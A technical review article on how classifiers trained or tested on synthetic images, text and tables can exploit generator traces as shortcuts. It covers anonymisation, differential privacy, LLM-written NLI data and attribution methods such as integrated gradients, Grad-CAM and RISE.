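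*From Redaction to Restoration* (Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) warns that models can use both the text printed on a medical scan and the black box that hides it as shortcuts. Its method removes the text and fills the gap with Stable Diffusion 2. If scans of one class contained text more often than scans of the other, a classifier could use traces left by the generator instead of the text. The researchers report that the restored scans remained useful for training, but they had added the text themselves, using invented content and random positions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where redaction is correlated with diagnosis.

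Anonymisation can also remove a shortcut. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined 400,000 document images from litigation, many stamped with identification codes. The codes helped predict a document's type because they reflected how the documents had been numbered. Erasing a code could change a classifier's answer. The researchers removed the codes from the whole collection.

The largest test on voices, *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy* (Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,742 German speakers, including patients with several speech and voice disorders. Anonymisation made speakers much harder to identify. It had little overall effect on how well a network detected the disorders, though the effect varied between disorders.

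The researchers compared networks trained on original and anonymised recordings of the same speakers. They apparently anonymised patients and healthy speakers in the same way, so the anonymiser's trace would not reveal the diagnosis. But other clues may have survived. The healthy adults were 24 years old on average and the adult patients about 60, so a network could have separated them partly by how old they sounded. The stable scores show that anonymisation preserved whatever the network was using, which may not have been the disorder.

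Classifiers can exploit small differences in audio processing. According to *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023), the length of the silence at the start of a recording correlated with the label in a standard collection of real and fake speech. Removing the silence made detectors perform up to five times worse. An anonymiser that trimmed silences only from patients' recordings could create a similar clue.

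No study yet seems to have isolated a shortcut caused by anonymisation. To do so, researchers would have to anonymise one class more often than the other in the training data, then test the classifier on both original and anonymised examples of each class.

### Testing on synthetic records

If the test records are synthetic too, a developer can't see how the classifier performs on real ones. Van Breugel and colleagues measured how misleading synthetic test records can be for tabular data. They trained classifiers on the output of CTGAN, a GAN, then tested them on real records, new records from the same generator, and records from 20 versions of the generator trained with different random seeds.

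| Dataset | Real test records | Same generator | Several generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial) | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles (artificial) | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Adult income | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| SEER (prostate cancer) | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 |

Testing on the same generator's records overstated the classifiers' performance by about 0.10 on average, although it understated performance on the Covid-19 data. The researchers attribute the inflated scores to overfitting. The generator learns accidental patterns in its training data, the classifier learns them from the synthetic records, and its score rises because the synthetic test set contains the same patterns. This can happen even if one generator makes every record and G does not help predict the label.

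Tests on synthetic data can also favour the wrong model. On the cancer data, logistic regression did best on real records, but the same-generator test ranked it fourth out of seven and put a more complex model first. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Testing on several generators restored the correct order.

Using several generators would not help the developer in the hospital example. If each one replaced only the patients' records, a classifier that labelled synthetic records ill and real ones healthy would score 100% on every version. However, the hospital could release synthetic healthy records for testing without exposing any patients. A classifier that labelled most of them ill would probably be relying on the fact that they were synthetic. The hospital could also test outsiders' classifiers on its real patients and publish only the scores.

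Synthetic test data do have legitimate uses. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that they could give accurate estimates of a model's performance, including for small subgroups, even when the generator was trained on the real test set. The method may fail if there are only a handful of real examples. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) also argues that synthetic data can improve estimates of a model's error. The overview *Synthetic Data* (2022) describes another option, which is to use synthetic records only to choose a type of model and then train that model on the real records, so that generator traces don't affect the final training.

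### The spine-radiograph study

In *Demonstrating the successful application of synthetic learning in spine surgery* (2023), Schonfeld and Veeravagu used synthetic images for training and real ones for testing. They had 1,470 abnormal and 2,303 normal spine X-rays from a hospital in Hanoi, and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained a single StyleGAN2 generator that could produce images of either class as specified, so the synthetic images of both classes came from the same source.

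A second version, SpineGAN, had an additional training signal. The researchers first trained a classifier on real X-rays to recognise abnormal ones. This classifier then penalised the generator whenever its judgement of a synthetic image disagreed with the requested label. Let *x* be the image, *c* the requested label (1 for abnormal, 0 for normal) and *A(x)* the probability of abnormality that the classifier assigns. The standard form of the penalty is

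$$-\gamma\,[\,c\log A(x)+(1-c)\log(1-A(x))\,]$$

where γ sets its weight. (The published formula has the opposite sign on the first term, presumably a misprint.) If the generator is asked for an abnormal spine and the classifier gives the result a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30γ. At 0.9 it is only 0.11γ.

The researchers then trained new classifiers on 10,000 images from each generator.

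| Training images | AUC on real X-rays |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.856 |
| Standard GAN | 0.814 |
| SpineGAN | 0.830 |

These results are good evidence that synthetic images can contain much of the information needed for the task, because a classifier that relied only on traces absent from real X-rays would have scored about 0.5. SpineGAN's advantage is less certain, because the gap of 0.016 is about as large as the standard error of either score on a test set of about 755 images, and the study reports no repeated runs. SpineGAN's images were also supposed to be more varied, but their variety score is 0.0194 in the text and 0.0914 in the table.

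The additional penalty could add cues to the images that a classifier can use but a clinician would not accept, because it rewards any change that moves the classifier's output towards the requested label, whether or not the change looks like disease. *Learning Realistic Patterns from Unrealistic Stimuli* (2020) used a similar signal deliberately. It produced anonymised training data by repeatedly adjusting inputs to increase a trained classifier's output for a given class, aiming to transfer the classifier's knowledge without realistic examples. SpineGAN also had a discriminator that penalised unrealistic images, which would limit such cues but might miss faint ones.

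The test on real X-rays can't settle whether the new classifier relied on spurious features. Cues that exist only in synthetic images would not have helped it on that test. But if the first classifier had learned a spurious feature of the Hanoi X-rays, SpineGAN could have reinforced that feature, and the new classifier would have benefited from it on test images from the same hospital.

The published examples show why a check by radiologists would be useful. According to the captions, two of the eight SpineGAN images don't match the requested label, compared with three of eight from the standard GAN. One SpineGAN image was supposed to be abnormal but has no listed finding. It may contain a cue that only a classifier can detect, or it may be mislabelled. Schonfeld and Veeravagu report neither a blind reading by clinicians nor attribution maps, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

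Results on tabular data also support releasing synthetic data. Van Breugel and colleagues compared classifiers trained on real and synthetic versions of six datasets, testing them on real records. The average AUC was 0.927 with real training data, 0.889 with a single synthetic dataset, and 0.929 when they trained a classifier on each of 20 synthetic datasets and averaged the predictions. However, each additional generator trained on the same people's records can reveal more about them.

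### Differentially private generators

A generator can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one person. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *x* and *y* be two datasets that differ by one record. For every set *T* of possible results,

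$$\Pr[M(x)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(y)\in T]$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, one person's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, but at ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times.

The usual way to make neural network training private is to cap each example's influence on an update, then add random noise. This hurts rare classes most. Suppose an update uses records from 990 healthy people and 10 patients, each with an influence of at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The combined influence of the healthy records can be 198 times that standard deviation, but that of the patients' records can be only twice it. The generator therefore learns much less about what distinguishes the patients.

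Private generators can also change how common a class is. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) found that the PrivBayes generator made class sizes more equal, while PATE-GAN made them less equal. In both cases, classifiers trained on the output tended to lose more accuracy on minority groups, or to lose it less predictably. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) reported that removing some majority records before training the generator could make outcomes fairer without lowering accuracy.

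These experiments measured lost accuracy rather than reliance on traces, but the noise could also encourage classifiers to take shortcuts. If only the patients' records are synthetic, distortion makes them easier to distinguish from the real records of healthy people. Even if one generator produces both classes, it may distort the rare class more. The strength of the trace could then predict the label even though G does not.

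More recent image generators offer better compromises between privacy and accuracy. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on several image collections, including photographs of skin disease. A classifier trained on images from a fine-tuned diffusion model was 74.0% accurate, while one trained on real photographs without privacy protection was 73.4% accurate. A classifier trained on images from DP-Sinkhorn, a differentially private generator, was 56.7% accurate.

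DP-Sinkhorn provided more privacy than the diffusion model. The researchers simulated an attacker who tried to identify the training photographs while wrongly flagging 1% of the photographs outside the training set. The attacker identified 7.9% of the training photographs from the diffusion model's images and 3.6% from DP-Sinkhorn's. Guessing would identify 1%. However, the formal guarantees were weak, because the private generators in the comparison used ε between 10 and 500.

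Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, argue that data is not private just because it is synthetic, and that rare records remain the most exposed. A hospital that replaces only the records of a small group of unusual patients with synthetic ones may therefore protect those patients less than it expects, while also creating the strongest possible link between a record's source (real or synthetic) and its label.

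## Traces in generated text and tables

In text and tables, a generator's traces are word choices, lengths, impossible values and wrong combinations of values, rather than the checkerboards and spectral peaks that depend on a grid of pixels. Text also differs from most of the image examples in how a trace becomes tied to the label. A developer who needs film reviews will usually ask a language model for positive and negative ones separately, and the model may produce different traces in each. A trace can then predict the label even if one model wrote every example, so that the data source G never varies.

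### The habits of language models

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on several language models' answers to the same prompts could identify with high accuracy which model wrote each answer. Much of the evidence was in how often each model used particular words, but some remained in summaries of the answers, so the models also differed in what they mentioned. A classifier could barely distinguish texts that one model had written with different sampling settings, so changing those settings is unlikely to hide which model wrote a text.

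These habits can be much easier to detect in a longer text than in a single sentence. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a language model judge flagged 37% of single synthetic sentences as synthetic, compared with about 15% of real ones. It flagged 97% of whole synthetic reviews. Joining real sentences into equally long reviews did not have this effect, which suggests that the weak signals in the synthetic sentences added up.

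If a language model writes only one of the classes, a classifier can use the model's style to predict the label. MedHallu, a test of whether systems can recognise false medical answers, pairs human-written conclusions with false answers written by a language model. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) separated the two with an AUC of 0.821, using six surface features and no medical knowledge. Word count alone reached 0.710. A detector trained on such pairs could therefore score well by learning how the model writes.

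*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which fake-news detectors seem to have treated signs of machine writing as signs of fake news. They flagged fake news more readily if a language model had written it, and they also labelled real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. The second result is stronger evidence of the mistake, because paraphrasing should not change the facts.

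### Classifiers that see half the input

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise is "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the hypothesis "People are outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Two women are swimming in a pool" must be false (contradiction), and "The women are sisters" could be true or false (neutral).

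The label describes how a premise and a hypothesis are related, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should not be able to predict it. The same hypothesis about a pool can contradict a premise about hiking and follow from one about two women racing across a swimming pool. If every kind of hypothesis were equally common under all three labels, a hypothesis-only classifier would be right a third of the time.

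Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, ran this test on hypotheses written by language models from 2023. They started from SNLI, a dataset whose crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They gave the same instructions to four language models and checked 300 caption-sentence pairs from each. They discarded PaLM 2's output because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

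A BERT classifier, which is a small pretrained language model with a new final layer, scored 72% on the hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for SNLI, without seeing the premises. Classifiers of the same kind scored between 86% and 96% on hypotheses generated by three language models. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so bad labels don't explain the higher scores, at least for GPT-4.

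A few give-away words did much of the work. The table shows one word from each training set of 133,629 pairs.

| Author of the hypotheses | Word | Label it suggests | Share of uses with that label | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | swimming | Contradiction | 92% | 16,281 |
| Mistral | There | Entailment | 99% | 16,707 |
| Llama | Someone | Neutral | 100% | 4,092 |
| Crowd workers | sleeping | Contradiction | 84% | 1,747 |

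GPT-4 used "swimming" in about a third of its contradictions, apparently because people in photographs of other subjects are rarely swimming. Predicting "contradiction" whenever the word appeared and "entailment" otherwise would be right about 44% of the time. A simple word-counting classifier using ten well-chosen words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses but barely beat guessing on those written by crowd workers.

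The collection method encourages repetition because a language model that answers each prompt separately has no record of having already written "swimming in a pool" thousands of times. SNLI's crowd workers, by contrast, were told not to reuse sentences. The models may also copy from the prompt, whose example of a neutral hypothesis contained the word "someone".

Some of the give-away words reflect human habits, so they are not strictly generator traces. A BERT classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4 and 72% on new ones written by crowd workers. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same patterns as people's, but more consistently.

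Language models can also help break such links. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a method that keeps a hypothesis containing a give-away phrase and has a language model edit the premise until the label changes, so that the phrase appears with both labels. But people wrote the original premises, while the edited ones are partly synthetic, so the phrase and the source of the premise together may still predict the label, as background and source did when a developer filled the gaps in the bird dataset. Small edits make this pattern harder to exploit because they leave fewer signs that a model changed the premise.

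Before training the final classifier, developers can look for features that give away the label. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which used synthetic legal correspondence, trained a classifier on surface features such as length and the presence of a phrase, and required that it predict the label no better than it could with randomly shuffled labels. The researchers also planted known shortcuts to confirm that the check could find them. Some surface features are legitimate evidence for a particular label, so the researchers allowed those for that label only.

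### Training on model-written text

A classifier can learn patterns typical of a language model's output and still work on real text. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of classifiers to judge film reviews, sort news by topic and recognise spam. They trained some only on real text and others on the output of one of four language models. They then tried to tell the two kinds of classifier apart by their confidence on 200 new synthetic texts.

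This worked 88.2% of the time when the second kind had trained entirely on synthetic text, and 86.8% of the time when the synthetic share varied between 10% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model given the label in its prompt writes unusually typical examples, which makes the classes easier to separate. Yet the classifiers trained on synthetic text were about as accurate on real text as the others, partly because the researchers had refined their prompts to achieve this. Greater confidence on synthetic text therefore shows that a classifier has learned something specific to that text, but not that it has neglected the core feature.

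Results are worse on some harder tasks. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) trained networks to grade the sentiment of film-review sentences on a five-point scale. On a human-written test set, networks trained on human-written sentences were 58.1% accurate, while networks trained on the output of four more recent language models were between 38.3% and 43.0% accurate. Guessing would give 20%. Most of the synthetic sets were still easier to learn than the human one, and more elaborate prompts did not consistently change this.

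A shortcut would produce high scores in training and low scores on real text, but so could unreliable labels or a lack of variety. A further comparison by Lago and colleagues points more towards shortcuts. They trained new networks on only the third of the examples that a network had predicted most confidently. The easiest human examples were still good training data, but the easiest synthetic ones generally were not, so whatever made them easy was evidently of little use on real text.

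How much these traces matter depends on the task. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compared simple classifiers trained only on synthetic text from several language models with classifiers trained on real text, and the two groups performed equally well on at least one task.

### Impossible values and broken dependencies

The columns of a table constrain one another, so a generator that learns each column well can still combine their values wrongly. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026), two people and a language model independently noticed the same faults in synthetic census records, including education levels whose name and number didn't match, sexes that contradicted the stated family relationship, and people too young for their qualifications.

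Faults in synthetic tables are easy to miss among thousands of rows. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) proposes training a classifier to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones, using equal numbers of each, and then applying explanation methods to it. The paper works through two examples.

| | Adult (census records) | Nursery (school applications) |
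|---|---|---|
| Rows | 47,876 | 12,958 |
| Columns | 14, of which 6 numeric | 9, none numeric |
| Generator | TabSyn, a diffusion model | CTGAN, a GAN |
| Source classifier | XGBoost | XGBoost |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each of which sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers made ten synthetic versions of each dataset and trained a classifier on each version.

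They first measured which columns mattered overall. *Permutation importance* shuffles one column among the test rows and records how much worse the classifier performs. On the Adult data, the most important columns included age, weekly working hours, numerically coded years of education, and the number of people each row represents. Relations between columns also mattered, especially the one between education and occupation. The rankings were mostly stable across the ten versions, so TabSyn seems to introduce the same errors each time.

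Plotting the classifier's output against a single column showed some of TabSyn's mistakes. The real education codes are all whole numbers, but TabSyn also produced values in between, and the classifier used these to identify synthetic rows. TabSyn generated too few people in protective services, a rare occupation. It generated about the right number whose occupation was unknown, but the classifier still classified them as synthetic, probably because their other columns did not fit.

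Kapar and colleagues had removed the column of education level names because it duplicated the numeric codes, so their analysis couldn't have found the mismatch between the two that people noticed in the other study.

The Nursery data has no numeric columns, so fractional values can't be the problem, but the source classifier was still right about 70% of the time. CTGAN had got the frequencies of several categories wrong and had weakened the relation between a child's health and the final recommendation. The weakened relation harms a task classifier trained to predict the recommendation, even if it ignores every trace, because it would give too little weight to health.

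### Explaining a single row

To explain why the source classifier rejected a particular row, the researchers used *Shapley values*, which divide the classifier's output among the columns. Suppose that the columns of a row are revealed one at a time, and that v(S) is the classifier's expected output when only the columns in the set S are known. The Shapley value of column j is the average change in output when j is revealed, over every possible order of the p columns:

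$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In a made-up example, a classifier estimates the probability that a row with two columns, age and education, is real. The estimate is 0.50 with neither value, 0.30 with only age, 0.45 with only education, and 0.05 with both. Adding age changes the estimate by −0.20 if it comes first and −0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.30. Adding education changes the estimate by −0.05 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.15. The two Shapley values add up to the whole fall from 0.50 to 0.05.

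One synthetic row in the Adult data described a 17-year-old who had left school after seventh or eighth grade. The classifier gave it a 3.6% chance of being real. Only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds in the data had that level of education, and the average age of people who did was 49.

The explanation depended on how the researchers filled in the columns not yet revealed. When they drew those values from the table as a whole, the Shapley values attributed the result mostly to age. When they drew values consistent with the columns already revealed, age and education contributed about equally. In a third calculation, which scored pairs of columns separately, education alone made the row look slightly more realistic, but its combination with age showed that the row was synthetic. A developer who read only the first explanation might have tried to correct the age column instead of its relationship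 with education.

The researchers also looked for *counterfactuals*, small changes that would make the classifier accept the row as real. One raised the education code from 4 to 8. Another made the person 22 years old with a 25-hour working week. All four published counterfactuals also changed the weight, which the researchers attribute to its links with other columns. But the original weight was 261,872.28 and every replacement was a whole number, so a simple check for fractions might also have exposed the row.

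Kapar and colleagues warn that a source classifier may fail to separate real rows from synthetic ones simply because it is weak. Across six generators and eleven datasets, their tuned XGBoost models consistently did better than logistic regression and random forests, so a developer who tried only logistic regression would have overestimated the quality of the data. A small language model tested in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* was weaker still, and tended to call everything real on one census dataset and everything synthetic on another. A strong classifier can make the data look worse than they are by reacting to differences that may not matter in use, such as the number of decimal places.

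### What is available and what is used

As with images, a source classifier may find a difference that a task classifier does not use. Fractional education codes identify synthetic rows, but they help predict income only if they are more common at one income level. This would happen if a developer generated extra rows only for high earners. To check whether a classifier relies on the fractions, the developer could round the codes in synthetic test rows and count how many predictions change.

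Odunlami and colleagues explain the same limit theoretically. A perfect source classifier can exist only if the real and synthetic distributions don't overlap. In that case, a model's correct answers on synthetic examples don't constrain its answers on real ones, so it could follow opposite rules for the two, as the network they trained on wrongly labelled real images did. If the synthetic data covered everything that occurs in the real data, enough correctly labelled synthetic examples would rule such a model out.

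Hypothesis-only tests, too, show only what a classifier could use. Proebsting and Poliak cite earlier evidence that inference models given both sentences do use the premise, even where they could score well without it. They do not establish how much the give-away words harm such models.

### Pooling attributions over a dataset

Attribution scores for the task classifier are better evidence of which features it uses. For text, the scores usually apply to tokens (words or parts of words). But a developer can't read thousands of highlighted reviews, and a high score for "not" in one review is weak evidence of the classifier's general rule.

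Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, developed an early way to pool salience scores across texts. They represented each text as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, kept the scores of its five most influential tokens and set the rest to zero. They then grouped texts with similar lists and identified the tokens with the highest average scores in each group.

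The researchers first recovered a shortcut they had planted, then tried the method on 2,500 real film reviews that a BERT classifier had judged negative. In most groups, the leading tokens were words like "terrible" and "boring". In one group, with about 5% of the reviews, the leading tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". The reviewers had written ratings such as "3/10", so the classifier could predict the sentiment from the rating alone. An average over all 2,500 reviews would probably have hidden this pattern among the more common negative words.

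Of the reviews in that group, 98% contained a rating, and the group included half of the 245 reviews with ratings. The other half were scattered among the remaining groups, mostly because their digits had received low scores. Grouping by how strongly each word was associated with the predicted label did much worse. Only 12% of the reviews in its best group contained a rating, compared with 9.8% of the whole sample, because a digit such as "3" appears in both positive and negative reviews.

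The ratings came from human reviewers, but the same procedure could reveal a classifier's reliance on a language model's stock phrases. It is less suited to detecting reliance on length or on a style spread across a whole review, because there may be no single token that scores highly. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a newer approach that starts from patterns instead of tokens. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns in their wording or structure, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. The method then uses edited versions of the texts to test whether a pattern changes the classifier's answer.

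## What attribution analysis shows

When a text classifier's highest-scoring tokens are "3", "/" and "10", a person can guess that it uses ratings. An attribution map for an image only marks an area, and a person still has to work out what in that area matters. Developers can make maps for the task classifier, or for a source classifier if they want to look for traces before training anything else on the synthetic data. Researchers most often use integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE on images, and these methods differ in how much detail they show.

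### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much a classifier's output changes when one input value changes very slightly. It fails as a measure of a pixel's importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so it assigns the input no importance even though the input raised the output.

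Integrated gradients, the method they proposed, compares the image with a baseline, usually an entirely black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, so that all the pixels brighten together, and adds up the gradients along the way. For an image *x*, a baseline *x′* and a classifier output *F*, the score of pixel value *i* is

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

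In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much the output rose. For an image, the scores of all the pixels add up to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of *F(x)* − *F(x′)*.

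Because every pixel has its own score, the map can show a thin edge or a fine texture. But a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, because the factor *x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ is zero. The black frames in the skin-lesion images would therefore hardly appear on the map, even if a classifier relied on them. A developer can check for this by repeating the calculation with a white or noisy baseline.

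The scores also don't show how pixels work together. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and one input rises from 0 to 1 while the other rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reaches 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer. They also claimed that only their method had a certain set of desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets. These proofs concern how the method divides credit among pixels, so they don't guarantee that a person will understand the map.

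### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network contains many filters, and each one produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of the same name, normally uses the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to large structures such as parts of objects. It first gives each feature map a weight. If *y*ᶜ is the score for class *c*, *A*ᵏ is the *k*-th feature map and *Z* is its number of cells, the weight is the average gradient over the cells:

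$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 would score −0.5, but negative scores are set to 0, so the attribution map shows only evidence for the class.

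Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass through the network. It also separates classes well. Given a picture of a cat and a dog, it highlighted whichever animal matched the class being explained, whereas some earlier gradient methods produced nearly the same map for both.

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. In VGG, a standard image network, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels fits into each cell twice in each direction, so the map can't show it. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that a map could locate a cat without making clear why the network called it a *tiger* cat. They suggested multiplying the map by a finer one made with another method.

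### RISE

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides random parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. It needs no access to the network's internal workings, so a developer can use it on a classifier that is available only as an online service. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score each pixel λ of an image *I* as

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

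Here *N* is the number of masks, *M*ᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask *i* keeps pixel λ and 0 if it hides it, *f* is the classifier's score for the masked image, and 𝔼[*M*] is the chance that a mask keeps a given pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, apart from the masks' soft edges, this is the classifier's average score when the pixel is visible.

Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is 0.9 whenever the paw is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and each mask keeps half the picture. The paw then scores 0.9. Every other part scores 0.5, because the paw is visible in half of the masks that keep that part. Even irrelevant areas therefore score above zero on a RISE map, so an area's importance depends on how far it scores above the rest.

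Petsiuk and colleagues made each mask by randomly switching the cells of a 7 × 7 grid on or off, then smoothly enlarging the grid and shifting it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Some maps were still noisy, especially when objects differed in size.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one map | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20–300 gradient calculations | One pixel |
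| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | One run and part of a backward pass | One cell, for example 16 pixels wide |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000–8,000 runs | Roughly one cell, 32 pixels wide |

RISE works best when the evidence is in one place. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital. If each mask hides half of the regions at random, the chance of hiding all 36 is about one in 70 billion, so the classifier's score would hardly ever fall and RISE's map would be almost flat.

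Researchers disagree about how to judge attribution methods. Petsiuk and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. On ResNet-50, the area under the resulting curve averaged 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. They preferred this test to checking whether the map falls on the object, because a classifier might recognise a car by the road under it, and a good map would then have to highlight the road. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to such tests in 2017 because an image with missing pixels may look unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's confidence could fall for that reason alone.

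### Maps of a task classifier

*From Fake to Real* used RISE, which maps the image regions that influence a prediction, on classifiers trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images. One was trained to recognise smiles, but few of the women in its real training photographs were smiling. It labelled a smiling face "not smiling", and the map highlighted areas unrelated to the smile. A second classifier, trained on synthetic and real images in separate stages, labelled the same face correctly, and its map highlighted the mouth.

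The researchers also made attribution maps for the dogs and birds of SpuCo Animals, in a version where 99.9% of each class appeared against its usual background. They used one real and one synthetic picture of each of two rare combinations, a big dog indoors and a small dog outdoors. For the real big dog, the classifiers trained on a mix of real and synthetic images relied on a man's feet, the floor and what looked like the bottom of a couch. For the synthetic dogs, their maps highlighted generator errors, such as a paw with three toes instead of four. This was true both when the researchers filled the gaps with synthetic images and when they added equal numbers to every group. The maps for two-stage training, which also gave higher worst-group accuracy, focused on the dog.

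A few example pictures can't show how often this happens, and the researchers didn't score the maps, for example by measuring the share of attribution that fell outside the dog. The background is the more convincing evidence, because a couch has no bearing on a dog's size. The toes are harder to interpret, because a classifier might use a dog's paw whether or not it had the right number of toes. RISE would also have trouble separating the toes from the rest of the paw with masks as coarse as those of Petsiuk and colleagues.

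If the paw reveals that the dog is synthetic, the classifier could combine that clue with the background, as in the bird example. RISE would produce a similar-looking map if the classifier treated the two clues separately. If the classifier's score is 1 when both the paw and the background are visible and 0 otherwise, RISE gives each of those areas 0.5 and the rest of the picture 0.25. If each area instead adds 0.5 to the classifier's score, RISE gives each area 0.75 and the rest 0.5. The difference is 0.25 in both cases. Hiding only the paw would tell the rules apart, because the classifier's score would fall to 0 under the combined rule and to 0.5 under the other.

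*From Fake to Real* supports the maps with a t-SNE plot of the classifiers' internal features, which arranges points in two dimensions so that similar ones stay close together. Real and synthetic images formed two separate clusters when classifiers were trained on a mix of both, and the clusters were closer together after two-stage training. The plot covers many more images than the maps do, and it shows that the classifiers trained on mixed data kept information about the data source. But a classifier can represent the source without using it to make predictions, and the clusters could also reflect differences in content, such as how large the animals appear. The plot and the maps are consistent with a shortcut, but the classifiers' accuracy on each subgroup is still stronger evidence.

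One face-swapping study suggests that attribution maps may highlight facial features when both classes contain the generator's traces. Jain, Memon and Togelius (2022), in *A Dataless FaceSwap Detection Approach Using Synthetic Images*, trained a detector entirely on faces from StyleGAN3. The "real" class contained unaltered synthetic faces, and the "fake" class contained synthetic faces that a second program had swapped. The maps showed that this detector's output was most sensitive to the areas around the eyes, nose and mouth. A detector trained on real photographs and swapped versions of them had more diffuse maps that included some background. The researchers hypothesised that StyleGAN3's traces in both classes had masked the swapping program's faint traces, so the detector had to learn larger features.

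The evidence is a few example maps, and detectors with tidier maps weren't consistently more accurate. When the detectors were trained on swaps from one program and tested on swaps from another, the one trained on synthetic faces was 88.0% accurate, compared with 99.7% for the one trained on real photographs. On a separate collection of celebrity faces, the detector trained on synthetic faces did better, scoring 85.1% to the other's 74.4%. A developer therefore can't identify the better classifier by picking the one whose maps look more sensible.

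### Maps of a source classifier

A developer who has not yet trained a task classifier can train a source classifier and examine its maps. Kapar and colleagues did something similar with census records, where they could name the faulty columns. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues applied the idea to images from 40 combinations of generator and image collection in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (October 2026). They wanted to measure how realistic each generator's images were, but their results also show how far a source classifier can be trusted.

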